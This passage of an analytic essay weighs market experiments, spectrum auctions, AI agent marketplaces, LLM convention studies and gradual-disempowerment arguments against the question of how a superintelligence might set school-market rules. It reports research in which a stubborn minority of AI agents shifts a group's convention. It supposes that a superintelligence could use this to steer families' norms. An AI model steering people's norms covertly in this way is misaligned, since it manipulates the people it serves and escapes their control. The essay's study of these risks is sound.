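3. Those two drop out and the others carry on. The second school bids 52, and the first owner accepts.
4. The market closes when nobody left can agree. The third school will pay at most 40, and the third owner needs 80.

The first trade creates a gain of 90 − 50 = 40 and the second a gain of 70 − 20 = 50, for a total of 90. No other set of trades would create more, so the market's allocative efficiency, the share of the possible gains that traders obtain, is 100%. If the third school had called out first and taken the cheapest hall, the second school would have gone without one. The total gain would have been 60 and the efficiency 67%.

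### Smith's classroom markets

The economist Vernon Smith's *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962) reported ten experimental markets, most of them with students. Each buyer held a card showing the most they could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, and each seller held a card showing the least they could accept. Buyers and sellers called out prices for five to ten minutes, then started again with the same cards.

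In the first market, the buyers' and sellers' limits both ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. The theory of supply and demand predicts six trades at $2.00. The average price was $1.80 in the first period and between $2.02 and $2.03 in the last three. Prices moved close to the predicted level in eight of the ten markets, though no trader knew that level.

The cards also allowed a different outcome. Smith pointed out that every buyer could have traded with the seller whose card showed the same figure. That would have made eleven trades with no gain for anyone, whereas the six trades that theory predicts create a gain of $7.50.

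Edward Chamberlin had earlier let students walk around a room and haggle in pairs. Gjerstad and Shachat report in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that his prices were volatile and his traders obtained only a fraction of the possible gains. Smith's rule that everyone hears every offer may explain the difference. But Smith also let his students trade for several periods, while Chamberlin's had only one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the rule's effect.

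Smith came closer to isolating the effect of a rule in his eighth market. For four periods only the sellers could name prices, as in most shops, and he expected this to keep prices high. In the first period, five buyers paid between $2.69 and $2.80, above the $2.25 that theory predicted. After watching later buyers pay as little as $2.00, they refused high offers, and the average price in the next three periods was between $2.12 and $2.20. When Smith let buyers name prices too, the average rose to $2.23 and then to $2.29.

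The rule that silenced the buyers ended up helping them, although Smith had predicted the opposite. But he tested only one group and never tried the two rules in the reverse order, so some of the change may have come from practice.

The traders' motives also mattered. In another market, every seller had the same limit of $3.10. Prices should have fallen to that level but stayed about 20 cents above it. The students were not paid and had little reason to sell without a profit. In a later run with the same trading rules, traders received their profits in real money, plus five cents for each trade, and by the third period every sale was at $3.10.

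### Traders that bid at random

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, kept the double auction but removed almost all of the traders' intelligence. The work grew out of a course on computer trading that Sunder taught after the 1987 stock market crash. Sunder's *The Importance of Structural Rationality* (2022) describes three markets with the same supply and demand, each with six buyers and six sellers. The traders were students in the first market, programs written by students in the second, and twelve copies of a program that picked prices at random in the third.

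Each buyer program bid a random amount between zero and what the good was worth to it, and each seller program asked for a random amount between its cost and $200. The programs had no memory, no ability to learn and no strategy for getting a good price. Their market still reached an efficiency of about 99%, virtually the same as the students'. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for the bug they assumed had caused this. They found many bugs, but fixing them didn't change the result.

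A small calculation explains part of it. Suppose a hall is free for one evening. It is worth 100 to an orchestra school and *v* to each of a large crowd of other groups. They all bid at random between zero and what the hall is worth to them, and the highest bidder gets it. In a large enough crowd, somebody will bid almost exactly *v*. The orchestra school therefore wins only if its own bid is above *v*, which has a probability of 1 − *v*/100. The expected value of the evening is

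100(1 − *v*/100) + *v*(*v*/100) = 100 − *v* + *v*²/100.

If *v* is 10, the expected value is 91, because the others seldom win. It is also 91 if *v* is 90, because although the others usually win, little is lost when they do. The worst case is *v* = 50, which gives 75. This is the 75% lower limit that Sunder reports for two basic rules: higher bids take priority, and bidders must honour their bids. Allocating the hall by lot among a large crowd would give an expected value of about *v*, which could be close to zero.

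Letting sellers name prices as well raises the limit further, to 81%, if the traders can bid over many rounds. With only one round, it would be 50%. Gode and Sunder (2003), in *Double Auction Dynamics*, studied price ceilings set above the level at which a market should settle. In theory such a ceiling has no effect, but it does affect laboratory markets.

Gjerstad and Shachat think the 1993 result gives the rules too much credit. Gode and Sunder had described the ban on loss-making bids as part of the market's discipline, but it describes how the traders behave. The organizers of a market could not enforce such a ban, because they cannot know what a hall is worth to a school. Without the ban, the random programs' prices were much more volatile and their market was not efficient, so the traders needed some good sense for the market to work well.

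They also dispute that prices settled. In their own runs, the typical standard deviation of prices within a period was 8.53 with random programs and 1.70 with people. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* repeated the 1993 simulation and found that the result depended crucially on a detail of the trading rules that nobody had noticed.

The objection about losses matters a good deal for schools. Traders in these markets can read on a card whether a deal is bad, but parents may take years to find out that a school has taught their child little, and no bidding rule can make up for that delay.

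The random market's rules nearly fixed the total gain but not each trader's share, and a rule-maker might control either. Prices were so scattered that a buyer might get a bargain in one period and pay almost its limit in the next. This fits Hayek's claim that a rule-maker determines an order's general character and leaves the details to circumstances. Gode and Sunder could rely on the 99% without knowing which traders would do well, but a superintelligence that could foresee every bid would know that too.

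### The same auction in different countries

In 2000 and 2001, European governments sold licences to run third-generation (3G) mobile phone networks. The airwaves were much the same everywhere, and most analysts expected them to be worth a similar amount per person across Western Europe. Klemperer (2001), in *How (Not) to Run Auctions*, asks why the British government raised 650 euros per person and the Swiss only 20. The figures below come from van Damme (2002), in *The Dutch UMTS-Auction*.

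| Country, in order of sale | Existing operators | New licences | Euros per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4 | 5 | 650 |
| Netherlands | 5 | 5 | 170 |
| Germany | 4 | 6 | 620 |
| Italy | 4 | 5 | 210 |
| Austria | 4 | 6 | 105 |
| Switzerland | 3 | 4 | 20 |
| Belgium | 3 | 4 | 45 |
| Denmark | 4 | 4 | 95 |

Different rules explain less of this than one might expect, because the Netherlands, Italy and Switzerland all roughly copied the British auction, in which prices rise until only as many bidders remain as there are licences. But each government used that design in a different situation.

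Britain had four existing operators and five licences, so at least one licence had to go to a newcomer, and nine newcomers bid. The Netherlands had five existing operators and five licences. Van Damme roughly estimated that a Dutch licence was worth about 5 billion euros to a firm with a third of the market and 0.5 billion to a newcomer. In a rising auction, an existing operator can always respond to a newcomer's bid with a higher one, so newcomers had little reason to enter. The strongest newcomers partnered with existing operators instead. Versatel was the only newcomer to bid on its own, and it stopped after a rival threatened to sue.

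In the week before Switzerland's sale of four licences, the number of bidders fell from nine to four because the government allowed them to join forces. The government then tried to change the rules, but the bidders successfully argued that the law bound it to the original ones. They paid barely more than the minimum price, which the government had set very low.

Other things changed between the sales too. Investors lost enthusiasm for 3G as the sales went on, and Klemperer attributes the low prices of 2001 to this. But it cannot explain the Dutch price, because the Dutch sale came between the British and German ones (Klemperer 2002). Bidders in later sales also knew from the earlier ones who was likely to win, which discouraged the weaker firms. And Britain had spent years preparing its sale and attracting newcomers to it.

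There were only eight sales, and they differed in so many ways that nobody can say how much of the gap came from any one cause. Klemperer was the principal auction theorist advising the British government, so he was comparing his own work with other people's. He believes the Dutch should have ended their auction with sealed bids, which give weaker firms a chance because stronger firms cannot see the bids they have to beat. Britain had planned such an auction when it expected to sell only four licences. The design did well in laboratory tests, but Britain dropped it once a fifth licence became available.

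Van Damme objects that raising money was never an official aim of the Dutch government, which wanted efficient use of the airwaves and a competitive market. He could not tell whether a newcomer would have served those aims better, because three of the five existing operators had been in business for only about two years.

Klemperer and another economist warned before the Dutch sale that it would attract very few newcomers. An official who listened to them could have chosen the rising auction knowing that the existing operators would probably keep the market to themselves, even though the rules favoured nobody by name. A superintelligence that auctioned school buildings in the same way would know the probable outcome in every town.

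### A rule that an AI wrote to win votes

In *Human-Centred Mechanism Design with Democratic AI*, Koster and colleagues (2022) had an AI write the rule for dividing a shared fund in a four-player game. The players started with unequal amounts of money, and each decided how much to put into the fund. The fund grew before the rule divided it among them.

The researchers first recorded people playing and voting on rules, and trained simulated players to behave as those people had. An AI then adjusted its own rule to win as many of the simulated players' votes as it could. New groups of people played under the AI's rule and a rule designed by humans, and the majority voted for the AI's. The AI's rule partly made up for the players' unequal start and penalized those who contributed little.

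To see how much such a rule can matter, suppose one player has 10 and gives 5, the other three have 4 each and give all of it, and the fund grows by 60%, from 17 to 27.2.

| Rule for dividing the fund | Richer player | Each poorer player |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| In proportion to the amount given | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| In proportion to the share of one's money given | 3.9 | 7.8 |

The third rule, which is closest in spirit to the AI's, would win three votes to one if everyone voted for the rule that paid them more. Koster and colleagues recognized that a system built to please majorities might neglect minorities.

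The players, the AI and the researchers all shaped the resulting order. The players decided what to contribute and chose the winning rule by vote. The AI found that rule, but the researchers had given it the goal of winning a majority vote. If they had told it to maximize the income of the poorest player, or to win everyone's consent, it might have found another rule. The researchers also decided that there would be one fund, four players and no way to leave.

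The final vote is also weaker evidence of approval than it seems, because the AI had shaped its rule to win that vote. But the AI did not argue for the rule or hide what it was like to live under, and the players had tried both rules before they chose. That put them in a better position than most voters, including the region's families, who could hardly try two sets of school rules with the same child.

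### AI agents that take the first offer

If families used AI agents to deal with schools, the agents' habits would affect the market. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft to study such habits. Some agents acted for customers who wanted a particular meal or a building job, and others for the businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. A customer's agent could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay. A purchase succeeded only if it met every requirement, and lower prices earned higher scores.

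Several models came close to the best possible result when the researchers gave each agent the three most suitable businesses. They did worse when they had to find businesses themselves. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with OpenAI's GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 set to reason very little, and by 65% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. They chose it between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and hardly ever chose the third. This is harmless if the later offers are no better, but otherwise a business gains more by answering quickly than by cooking well or charging less.

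Sunder's analysis shows how much harm this could do. If a good goes to whoever bids first, and buyers arrive in random order, the best buyer among *n* others misses out with probability *n*/(*n* + 1). With nine others, that is nine times in ten, the same as if there were no market. Sunder finds that a market does better if it collects bids before picking one.

A marketplace for agents could do the same by holding all offers for a minute and then showing them together. This might help, because when Bansal and colleagues listed three identical businesses in different orders, the stronger models chose each position about equally often. The problem seems to be how the agents handle offers that arrive one after another, and a rule change could prevent that situation without changing the agents.

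The models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more patient. The market was also static, so businesses couldn't learn to answer faster, nor customers to distrust an agent that always did the same thing. Some research that Hadfield and Koh cite suggests that the pricing programs that learned to keep prices high also try too few alternatives, and that forcing them to experiment lowers prices.

### Conventions that nobody chose

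Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied a social order that doesn't rely on prices. They repeatedly paired AI agents at random within groups of 24 to 200. Both agents in a pair picked a name from the same list, earning points if the names matched and losing points if they did not. Each agent remembered only its own recent meetings, and none knew that it belonged to a larger group.

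The whole group nevertheless settled on one name. No agent had proposed it to the others and no rule favoured it, so the convention was a spontaneous order. But the choice of name was not just luck, because groups of the same model tended to settle on the same names, even where a single agent tested alone showed no preference among them. A rule-maker who examined each agent separately would have missed this tendency.

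The researchers then added agents that stuck to a different name. Once there were enough of them, the rest of the group switched to that name. The number needed depended on the model and on which name the group was already using, but a minority could be enough.

The outcome of this experiment changed without anyone having to change the rules. If most families in the region relied on AI agents to recommend schools, whoever controlled a stubborn minority of those agents might shift what all the others treated as normal. A superintelligence could do this as an ordinary participant, even after giving up all power over the school rules. But the convention in the experiment was unusually easy to change, because every name was as good as any other. Families who care whether their child learns music have a reason to resist that the agents picking names lacked.

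### An economy of agents that pay one another

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether payments can coordinate AI agents without a manager. Each agent was a set of written instructions for the same underlying model and could do only part of a task, such as planning a solution or checking it. At every step, the agents bid for the right to act. The winner paid its bid to the agent that acted before it, and any reward for solving the task went to the agent that finished it.

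Suppose a planner bids 2, a solver bids 5 and a checker bids 7, and a correct answer earns 10. The planner pays 2 to the system and receives 5 from the solver. The solver receives 7 from the checker, and the checker collects the 10. Their profits are 3, 2 and 3. If the answer is wrong, the checker loses 7, though the others still profit. A checker that keeps buying bad work goes bankrupt, and the solver then loses its customer.

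All agents also paid rent. The system deleted agents that ran out of money and replaced them with versions meant to correct their faults. It made altered copies of the rich agents. A newcomer's first bid was always slightly above the highest rival bid, so every newcomer got at least one trial.

On a set of mathematics problems, the best run raised the group's score from 15.9% to 57.0%, compared with 51.9% for a single agent that could do the whole task. But the average run scored below the single agent, at 43.9%. The economy did better on questions about company finances, where Qi and colleagues also removed its parts one at a time.

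| Version | Average score | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full economy | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without altered copies of rich agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Without corrected versions of failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |
| Single agent with every tool | 45.0% | 45.0% |

Removing the auctions lowered performance by 4.5 points on average, while removing the corrected newcomers lowered it by 26.5. In this system, choosing among existing agents by price mattered far less than the supply of new ones. That may be partly because each agent's bid was fixed for life, so prices could not adjust as Hayek's price of tin does. The result still suggests that a superintelligence writing school rules should give at least as much attention to how new schools get their first chance as to how families are matched with existing ones.

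The researchers also added an agent that had all the tools, to see whether it would take over. Its copies multiplied briefly and then died out, while the specialists flourished. This is only mildly reassuring about a superintelligence that competes as one provider among several, because the generalist ran on the same model as its rivals and so was no more intelligent than they were.

Qi and colleagues set the rent, the rewards and the terms of entry, though no manager told these agents what to do. Raising the rent tenfold, cutting the rewards to a fifth or quadrupling them lowered the average mathematics score by 2 to 5 points. So within these ranges, the exact settings mattered less than whether new agents could enter.

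### Why fixed goods say little about new ones

Allocative efficiency is the share of the possible gains that traders obtain, so an experimenter can measure it only by knowing what every good is worth to everyone. Smith knew these values because he had written them on the traders' cards. In the example of the halls, the traders obtained 90 out of a possible 90. Suppose the third owner could also have turned his hall into a recording studio for the evening at the same cost of 80, and the third school would have paid 200 for it. The possible gains would then have been 210, of which the traders obtained only 43%. The experimenter would still have recorded 100%, because none of the cards included the studio.

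The simulated planner that beat two markets in June 2026 had the same limitation, as did Microsoft's marketplace, where the menus never changed. These tests give a rule-maker some reason to hope that people will use existing options well, but they don't show whether the same rules would lead anyone to think of a new one, such as a forest school.

Smith tried a somewhat better test in a trial run with eleven sellers. Before each period, sellers decided whether to produce, and they lost the cost of anything left unsold. Prices approached the predicted level of $4.50 more slowly than in his other markets. In the last two periods, a seller with a cost of $4.25 stayed out, despite being able to make a profit at the predicted price. Sellers therefore found it harder to decide correctly whether to enter the market than to trade in it, even though they already knew what to make and what it would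 cost.

*Economy of Minds* came closer to invention. In a chip design task, its agents repeatedly found an efficient way to arrange calculations that nobody had given them as a template. But engineers already knew the arrangement, and Qi and colleagues had chosen the measure of success, a combination of energy and time, before the agents began. A school founder has no such measure, and if Buchanan was right that people form their preferences as they choose, families could not have supplied one in advance.

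An experiment on invention would have to let people offer goods that the experimenter had never listed, and let others spend their own money on them. The experimenter could randomly assign groups to different rules, such as with and without a guaranteed trial for newcomers, and see which groups ended up with things their members were glad to have. The experimenter could then compare the sets of rules with each other, but not with the best possible outcome, which nobody would know.

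## Whether markets and institutions would go on serving people

In most of the market experiments, the experimenter gave buyers something to spend. Outside the laboratory, most people get their money by working. If AI came to do nearly all work better and more cheaply, a superintelligence that left markets to create people's options would be relying on buyers who had lost their wages. The region's founders open schools because families or a public fund can pay for them, and neither source of money is certain to last.

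### Why economies, cultures and states have needed people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, turn this worry into a general argument. They call a system aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want, and they apply the word to economies, cultures and states as well as to AI. The argument does not require any AI to seize power:

1. Economies, cultures and states now broadly give people what they want, but nothing in their nature guarantees this.
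2. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work, the unintended influence fades and the deliberate kind weakens too. A strike means little to an employer who no longer needs the strikers.
4. Markets and governments already reward some things that harm people, and AI would pursue those rewards more effectively.
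5. A loss of influence in one system spreads to the others, since wealth can buy favourable laws and laws can create more wealth.
6. People may end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, which Kulveit and colleagues call disempowerment, and they may have no way back.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to paying for labour. Much of the money therefore circulates between people, who earn it as workers and spend it as buyers. A woman can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because she earns wages herself.

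Firms could break this circle without any ill will, because a firm that has humans check every decision will tend to lose business to one that does not. Expectations speed up the change. A student who thinks AI will soon draft most contracts has less reason to study law, and firms that cannot find lawyers will automate sooner.

Culture has also depended on people to carry it, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. A belief that AI systems spread among themselves could outlast the people it harmed. Governments have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped persuade rulers to build schools and extend the vote, and that police who can refuse an order limit what a ruler can do.

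They also point out that every economy and state so far has relied on human work, so it is hard to know how much that reliance led them to serve people. If they did so mainly because people could vote, people could lose their jobs without losing their influence.

### States that live on oil

Rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or another resource, are the nearest thing to a test. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that a government funded by taxes on earnings benefits from educating its people, while one funded by oil needs only enough workers to pump and ship it. They expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to stop investing in people for the same reason.

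Oil states differ widely, however, in how well their people fare. Drago and Laine cite Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person, and each had kept one ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI before governments lose interest in their citizens, lists Oman among the states where most people live in abject poverty, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the fall in its child deaths.

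Eibl and Hertog argue that some rulers, especially in the Gulf, built welfare states because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that rulers would still fear revolt if they had AI surveillance and cheap armed drones. Norway, by contrast, did well because it was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Its oil fund now holds over $300,000 per citizen.

A government that does not need its people's taxes loses one reason to serve them, but it may have others. Even oil-rich Norway depends on human officials and soldiers, but a government run by AI might not. AI income also differs from oil income, because an oil field keeps most of its value if its owner does nothing, while AI companies must keep spending to stay ahead of rivals.

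Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, raises a similar worry. The paper distinguishes "networkers", who could work from home during the covid-19 pandemic, from "caretakers", who had to be physically present. Myerson suggests that the growth of networking jobs in the twentieth century created a large, literate middle class and may have helped democracy spread. AI could replace networking jobs first and leave fewer people directing larger organizations, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model of firms also predicts.

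### How people could get richer and matter less

Some invented growth rates show how people could lose influence without getting poorer. Suppose people account for 95 of every 100 spent at the start and AI-run firms for the other 5. People's spending grows by 2% a year and the firms' by 20%. After *t* years, people's share is

95(1.02)ᵗ / (95(1.02)ᵗ + 5(1.2)ᵗ).

| Year | People's spending | AI-run firms' spending | People's share |
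|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| 10 | 116 | 31 | 79% |
| 20 | 141 | 192 | 42% |
| 30 | 172 | 1,187 | 13% |
| 40 | 210 | 7,349 | 3% |

By year 20, people spend almost 50% more than they did at the start, but builders get most of their orders from firms. The owner of an empty hall may earn more by filling it with computers than by renting it to an orchestra school. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people remain well off but direct less and less of what the economy does.

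People can become worse off in absolute terms if they and firms bid for the same scarce things. If rents rise in line with total spending, which more than triples by year 20, a family that spent 30% of its income on rent would then need 67% for the same home. By year 30, the rent would be more than twice its whole income.

The table does not show whom the firms are spending for. A firm that buys computers now to teach children next year is still serving families, and a firm that pays its profits to human owners lets them decide what to buy. People's falling share is a problem only to the extent that the firms have stopped using their money for human purposes.

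### Whether good values survive competition

In *Can Goodness Compete?*, Carlsmith (2025) separates labour from the values that direct it. When a parent hires a guard to protect her children, the guard does the work, but her care for the children directs it. Carlsmith thinks human labour will almost certainly become uncompetitive in the long run, but human values might still compete if AI did the work on people's behalf.

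Competition could defeat those values in two ways. In an arms race, every side would prefer smaller arsenals and more money for other things, so the remedy is an agreement they can all trust. The harder case is competition with what Carlsmith calls locusts, agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, so nobody can reach an agreement with them to slow down.

Carlsmith takes from Paul Christiano the hopeful assumption that agents with good values can copy any strategy that ruthless agents use, and differ only in what they finally do with their winnings. But people have to spend some of their resources on living while the competition continues. Suppose two groups each own half of an economy, and both earn 20% a year. The ruthless group reinvests everything. The other group spends a quarter of its earnings on food, music and its children, and so grows by 15% a year.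 After 50 years, its share of the economy has fallen to about 11%.

Good values may bring other handicaps, such as refusing to lie, stopping to reflect, and protecting fragile human bodies. Carlsmith is unsure how bad a world of locusts would be, because they would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and might be conscious or find it useful to cooperate. Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures would require people to restrain some kinds of competition, but warns that the control needed could bring stagnation or tyranny.

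Hanson is more relaxed in *Earth: A Status Report*. He accepts that his descendants will keep competing and that evolution will change them, including their values where necessary.

The region's schools show why it matters what competitors compete for. As long as families controlled the money, a chain of schools that spent every surplus on opening more schools could grow quickly only if families wanted to send their children there. If the chain could instead grow by selling computing services to other AI-run firms, families that disliked it could do little to restrain it.

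### Spreading ownership

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues never explain why AI systems would end up owning anything. People would lose their wages, but some would still own the machines, and AI could invest for them. If AI systems did earn wages, people could tax those wages at over 50%. He concludes that power would be concentrated in a few people rather than lost by everyone. He thinks all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than a few people gaining extreme power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

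This makes little difference to a family that owns nothing. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that the ability to work is naturally spread fairly evenly, since nobody can accumulate brains, while a few people own most of the capital. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and Patel explain why this concentrated ownership has mattered less than it might have. Hammers lose value when there are too few workers to use them, so a growing stock of hammers has raised the value of labor. Full automation would remove that link. Trammell and Patel expect the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors to own nearly everything, and see no obvious solution. According to Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), they consider a global progressive tax on capital essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

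Handing out equal shares once would not be enough. Some people would sell theirs. Others would keep their shares but spend part of the income, and they would fall behind those who reinvested it all, as in the locust example. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who had most of the advantages at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

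A government could keep redistributing, but the families would then depend on it. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. A government funded by taxes needs its citizens to be productive, but it gains economic power over them if they live on its payments. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents to run, answers that people will still be able to vote and regulate. They would have those powers on paper, but the worry about rentier states is that a government with its own income may stop listening to voters.

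### Agents that bargain for their users

People might keep their influence by having AI agents of their own. In *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, Drago and Laine (2025) propose training each person's AI on that person's tacit knowledge, so that people remain worth dealing with and own what their agents earn. But an AI that has learned what a teacher knows can work without her. She benefits only if a rule gives her ownership of that AI and stops others from learning the same things by watching.

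Agents also differ in skill. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a one-week marketplace, AI agents bought and sold for the company's employees in San Francisco. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that 69 people took part and that the deals came to over $4,000, or about $22 each. Sellers with the stronger model earned $2.68 more per item, and buyers with it paid $2.45 less. Each gap is more than a tenth of the average price, yet people with the weaker model did not clearly notice their disadvantage.

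The stakes were small and the traders were colleagues. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found a smaller gap in simulated consumer deals, where buyers with weak agents paid roughly 2% more. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found the reverse in deals where neither side made a loss. The older and smaller GPT-4o-mini earned its buyer $3,349 on average, while GPT-5.2 earned only $2,059 because it left more for the seller. A more capable agent therefore does not always push harder for its owner, which might be better for society than for the owner.

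*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses remedies such as giving everyone a basic agent and matching agents of similar ability. It also predicts that agents will weaken online platforms' current power over their users. These remedies could make bargaining fairer, but they cannot give people anything to bargain with.

Krier imagines a factory that wants to emit more smoke. AI agents representing 10,000 residents coordinate in a nanosecond and name a single price for accepting it. This works because the residents have a right to refuse. If they had no such right, no labour the factory needed and hardly any money to spend on its products, even the best agents would have almost nothing to bargain with.

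### When switching helps

Customers can put pressure on a bad provider only if they can tell that it is bad, have somewhere better to go, and spend enough for their leaving to matter. The employees in Anthropic's market would not have met the first condition. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the second will hold for culture, because people may come to need AI to take part in public life at all, much as they need lawyers in court. The third becomes harder to meet as people's share of spending falls. In the spending example, a boycott by all human customers would remove 95% of sales at the start but only 3% in year 40.

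Switching providers can even make things worse. Trying to make the best case for Kulveit and colleagues' argument, Davidson imagines hundreds of companies that adapt AI models for different customers. Many people prefer an assistant that flatters them and plays down distant risks, so providers that tell unwelcome truths lose business. Although every provider is responding to its customers, the customers gradually lose control of the future.

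Davidson's main view is more hopeful. People would choose what culture to consume, see that those hooked on bad content were doing badly, and copy those who were flourishing. Because the process is slow, they could also deal with problems as they appeared, and truthful AI could warn them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, likewise argues that gradual scenarios leave out serious resistance from societies. They include feedback that worsens the slide towards catastrophe but none that slows it. Jedlička expects people's interpretations of AI to produce movements, counter-movements and major conflict, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive.

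History supports Jedlička's claim that people resist. It gives less reason to think they would succeed, because earlier protesters could withhold needed labour or appeal to soldiers who might refuse to fire. Resistance would probably work best early, while people still had those advantages, and a benevolent superintelligence could help by telling people this before they lost them.

### Choosing between guarantees and drift

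Besides warning people, the superintelligence could guarantee every family an income, protect their votes or reserve land for them. Such measures are hard for a single country, which risks falling behind its competitors if it gives up the profits of full automation, but the superintelligence might be able to resist that pressure. But making these guarantees means settling who owns what and who decides, so the superintelligence would be designing institutions at the constitutional level. If it paid the incomes itself, it would also gain the power over families that Kulveit and colleagues fear in a government.

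If a superintelligence guaranteed nothing, the region's schools might disappear even if it never interfered with them. Anyone could still found a school, but few families could pay for one, and founders would turn to customers who could. Neyman's night watchman would have kept the peace, and Krier's nested layers of law and choice could remain formally intact. But a superintelligence that had foreseen this could hardly claim to have left the outcome to the families.

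People can move away from today's purposes without losing control. Families might come to prefer AI teachers or stop caring about orchestras, and a superintelligence that prevented this would be holding them to an earlier generation's tastes. Hanson's acceptance of changing values is reasonable for changes like these, but it is less persuasive if an orchestra school closes because families who still want it have been outbid.

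*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence and any realistic means of restoring it. People often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. By this test, a superintelligence could let an order change a great deal without permanently disempowering the families, provided they could still reverse the changes if they disliked them.

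### Guarantees that leave the most to people

Guarantees differ in how much they require somebody to judge how other people should live. These run roughly from the least judgement to the most:

| Guarantee | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|
| An equal cash share of the economy's output | The percentage, and who counts as a person |
| Equal votes on the rules | Who may vote, and on which rules |
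| Land and energy for human use | How much people need, and where |
| Free schooling and other services | What people ought to have |
| Jobs for humans | Which work is worth keeping |
| Limits on AI-made culture | Which influences are bad for people |

Cash lets a family choose between a school, a boat and a year off. The payment should be a share of output rather than a fixed sum. In the spending example, an income fixed at the original 95 would be just over 1% of all spending by year 40. A guaranteed 20% share would give people about 1,500 that year and, ignoring any effect on growth, would reduce the firms' spending by about 18%. Setting the percentage would still be a large political decision, which the families could make themselves.

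Myerson would tax AI to subsidize education, since people may stop studying once employers pay less for human intelligence. The subsidy could well be good for them, but it assumes that they ought to study. A job guarantee relies more on such judgments, because an official has to decide which work deserves support. Competitors would also have a constant reason to get around the rule.

People would need both votes and money of their own. Without votes, they could not stop somebody from cutting their share of the payments, and without money, they could not easily pay for a newspaper, a lawyer or a campaign. Neither would help much if the superintelligence could set conditions on the payments or ignore the vote, so it would have to pay everyone alike and carry out lawful decisions even when it thought them unwise.

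Equal shares would not stop a locust from outgrowing everyone else. Banning locust-like values would require someone to inspect what people and AI systems want. A cap on how much land or energy one owner may hold would avoid that inspection, but a locust could evade the cap by splitting itself into thousands of owners. Someone would then have to decide which of those owners to count as one.

The hardest choice about the cash share is whether people may sell it. If they may, some will sell it permanently and regret it, and their children will start with nothing. But a ban on selling would mean the superintelligence overrules adults about their own property. One compromise would let people sell only the income their share pays during their lifetime, and give each child a new share at birth. A father could then sell his income and spend all the money, and his daughter would still have a share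 she could use to help found a school.
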